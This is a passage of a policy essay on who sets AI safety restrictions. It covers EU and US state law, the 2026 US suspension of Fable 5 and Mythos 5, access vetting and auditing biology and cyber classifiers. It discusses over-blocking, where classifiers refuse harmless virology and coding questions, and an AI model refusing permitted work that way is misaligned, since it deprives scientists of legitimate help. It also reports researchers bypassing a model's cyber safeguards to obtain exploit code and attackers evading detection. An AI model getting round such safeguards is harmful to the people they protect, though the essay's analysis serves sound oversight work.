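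Anthropic measures danger against the tools available in 2023, so the release of a strong open-weight model in 2026 would not reduce the danger it measures. That baseline works for estimating how much AI as a whole has added to the risk. A developer deciding whether to keep blocking virologists should also consider what an attacker could do today with a free open-weight model.

The best argument for a restriction that can be bypassed is that it helps detect people who try. Someone trying to get past a classifier on a hosted model usually fails a few times first, and each failure leaves a record that an investigator can read. Anthropic's inquiry into the chikungunya project began with a blocked request. The developers of a hosted model can also fix a jailbreak once they know about it, so an attacker who needs weeks of help may have to find several.

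An attacker who knows this has a good reason to use an open-weight model from the start and accept somewhat worse advice. Nobody else then sees the questions, and the attacker may leave no trace until ordering DNA or equipment. For this reason, Righetti and colleagues want governments to make DNA screening mandatory. Most suppliers shipped the disguised influenza orders in the 2023 test, so screening would need to improve much more before anyone could rely on it.

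## Who sets the restrictions: companies, governments and law

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which biology questions their models answer and which scientists get an exemption. Laws in Europe and the United States now require such companies to plan for catastrophic misuse, but let them decide where a restricted domain begins and ends. Governments have had more influence by intervening over particular models. The most forceful intervention was a US government order in June 2026 that took two Claude models offline three days after their release.

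### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models on the European market. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect them against theft and attack. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 as one way to meet these duties, but developers may comply by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026.

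Independent experts wrote the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies that sign it must assess a model before release and decide whether each risk is acceptable. If a risk isn't acceptable, they must add safeguards and assess the model again. CBRN is one of four risks that need particular attention (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The code calls for "appropriate" safeguards without specifying a biology classifier or any other domain safeguard. It gives staged access as an example, so a developer may relax a restriction for vetted users.

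In the code's introductory recitals, the drafters encourage targeted methods, such as "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledge that these take more technical effort. But recitals only guide how people interpret the rules, so a company that blocked almost all of biology, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5, could probably still comply.

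California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Information that is already public in a similar form doesn't count, so the sarin formula would be excluded. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing such risks. They choose their own safeguards, but once a company commits to one in its framework, such as running a biology classifier, the commitment is binding and California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company breaks it.

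New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators first passed a version that prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act closely follows California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of the 15 days California usually allows.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
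|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN risk | One of four risks that signatories must always assess | Expert-level help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk | Much the same as California |
| Specific domain safeguard | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Exemptions for vetted users | Allowed, with staged access as an example | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Publishing classifier error rates | Not required | Not required | Not required |

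None of the three gives scientists a right to challenge a block. A developer could face a penalty for allowing help with weapons but not for blocking a vaccine researcher, so the law gives developers a reason to block too much.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans, so it cut off everyone's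 access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If those tests are right, the technique gave an attacker almost no additional help.

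A senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The two accounts can both be true, because officials may have worried less about this technique than about how the company would handle a worse one.

On 26 June, the government let selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 organisations regained access. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed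 that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. According to Engadget, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards so they could test both before release.

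### A whole model or one domain

The order responded to a concern about cyberattacks, but it was over-inclusive because it covered every foreigner, whatever they used Fable 5 for. It was also under-inclusive because an American could have used the same technique. Anthropic cut off everyone, which closed that gap but meant that many more people with unrelated uses, such as translators and accountants, lost the model.

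A narrower order banning only cybersecurity would have been hard to enforce, because it would have depended on the classifier that restricted cybersecurity on Fable 5, which the government doubted. Suspending the whole model works even if every safeguard has failed, so it is a reasonable emergency measure while experts find out how serious a bypass is. Suspension is much harder to justify once they know that weaker models can do what the bypass allows.

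The eventual solution was a tighter domain restriction. Programmers went almost three weeks without the model, and when it returned, its new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Mythos 5 returned to its first users several days before Fable 5 did, even though it has fewer safeguards. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that the safeguards were sufficient for "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). The government was evidently quicker to trust a short list of vetted organisations than to trust a classifier on a model open to the public.

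### Governments and access decisions

US officials have also been involved in deciding which biologists can use Anthropic's best models. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program "in partnership" with the government, but didn't specify whether officials approve individual applicants or only helped to design the programme. A rejected biologist would need to know this to decide whether to complain to the company or to a government department. OpenAI, by contrast, describes the decisions in its Special Access Program as its own.

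A government can help with vetting because it may know things a company can't, such as whether a respectable institute also works for a foreign army. It can also contribute secret technical knowledge, as it did for the nuclear classifier. But its interests go beyond preventing misuse. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that the United States is said to oppose sharing Mythos with foreign governments because it wants to stay ahead in AI. A European vaccine laboratory as safe as an American one could therefore still have to wait for access, for reasons unrelated to biosecurity.

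The European Commission's attempt to get access to Mythos shows how much depended on Washington. Mint reports that Anthropic told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model. Anthropic had already been expanding access abroad. In late May it had proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. On 2 June it announced access for 150 more organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

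The two sides then spent months negotiating what ENISA could do with the model, and the export controls complicated the talks. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The article cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the UK's AI institute, one of the first outside the United States to test Mythos, did not get the new version either. ENISA specialises in cybersecurity, so the EU probably learned little about the restrictions on biology from ENISA's access.

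### Who should draw the boundary

Samwald and colleagues make a limited case for letting developers choose their safety methods. They argue that nobody has yet settled on the best way to make these models safe, so a company that achieves equal safety more efficiently by another method should get credit for it. A law that prescribed today's classifiers could prevent a company from replacing them with something better.

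Companies can also change restrictions faster than governments can. Anthropic trained its new cybersecurity classifier in less than three weeks and narrowed Fable 5's biology restriction within two months of launch. The US government took more than fourteen months to replace its policy on dangerous pathogen research. If a statute had set Fable 5's original biology restriction, the model might still be unable to explain proteins to students because the legislature had not yet amended the law.

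The reply is that technical knowledge doesn't qualify a company to decide how much medical research society should give up for a given reduction in risk. Patients and the potential victims of an attack bear most of the consequences, but they have no say in Anthropic's decisions. A company that also develops drugs has a stake in that decision.

Anthropic is a prominent advocate of public rules. In its June statement, it said governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of frontier models. Equal rules matter because if only one company restricts biology, scientists and attackers can both switch to a less cautious rival. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that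 the European code already goes beyond companies' usual practice by making signatories consider specific risks, including CBRN.

But public authority doesn't guarantee any of the qualities Anthropic listed. The government's June order came without a detailed explanation, and it applied to only one company even though, by Anthropic's account, competitors' models could do the same things. Equal rules can also have very unequal effects. Developers of open-weight models can't make anyone run a classifier, so a law requiring one on every capable model would in practice ban open-weight releases, which is a far bigger decision than where to draw a line within virology.

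The two cases can be reconciled if a public body decides how much risk and how much lost research are acceptable, and developers find a method that meets both limits. The European code addresses only risk, and it lets each company propose its own criteria for what is acceptable. Nobody has set a limit on how many harmless scientific questions a developer may block.

Governments would also need a standard for when to intervene over a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. But Anthropic ran those tests on its own product, so an official would want someone else to repeat them.

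### What an auditor would need to see

The European code requires companies to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. An audit of a domain restriction would need to cover the classifier, the fallback model and the vetting as well as the model, because they all affect how well the restriction works.

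An auditor would need the classifier's constitution, its threshold and a dated record of changes to both. Without the constitution, she couldn't tell whether a blocked question about Ebola was a mistake by the classifier or what the developer intended. She would also need access to the fallback model and to the main model with its safeguards off, to measure how much help a block removes.

To measure a classifier's error rates, an evaluator would have to send enough of her own requests in each field through the finished product. If 300 harmless virology questions trigger no flags, she can be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate for such questions is below 1%. Weapons requests that the classifier misses are hard to find by reading real conversations. If one conversation in a million is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing any. She would therefore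 need specialists to write harmful test requests, and the specialists in nuclear weapons would need a security clearance.

To judge the vetting, an auditor would need the rejected applications as well as the approved ones, the reasons for each decision, and any advice from government officials. Some evidence may be outside the developer's control. Under Anthropic's new storage system, customers keep the records of their own conversations, so an auditor looking for misuse by approved users would need the customers' cooperation too.

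An audit can show that a boundary is badly drawn, but it doesn't help users who have already been blocked. Anthropic states in its terms that a block doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the rules, and it invites people with dual-use work to apply for adjusted safeguards. This lets users request an exemption, but it doesn't help those who don't qualify for one. A proper appeal would need a reviewer who took no part in the original decision, a deadline, and some explanation of the decision. A full explanation could help an attacker revise the next application, so the developer might give it only to the reviewer and tell the applicant which documents would change the outcome.
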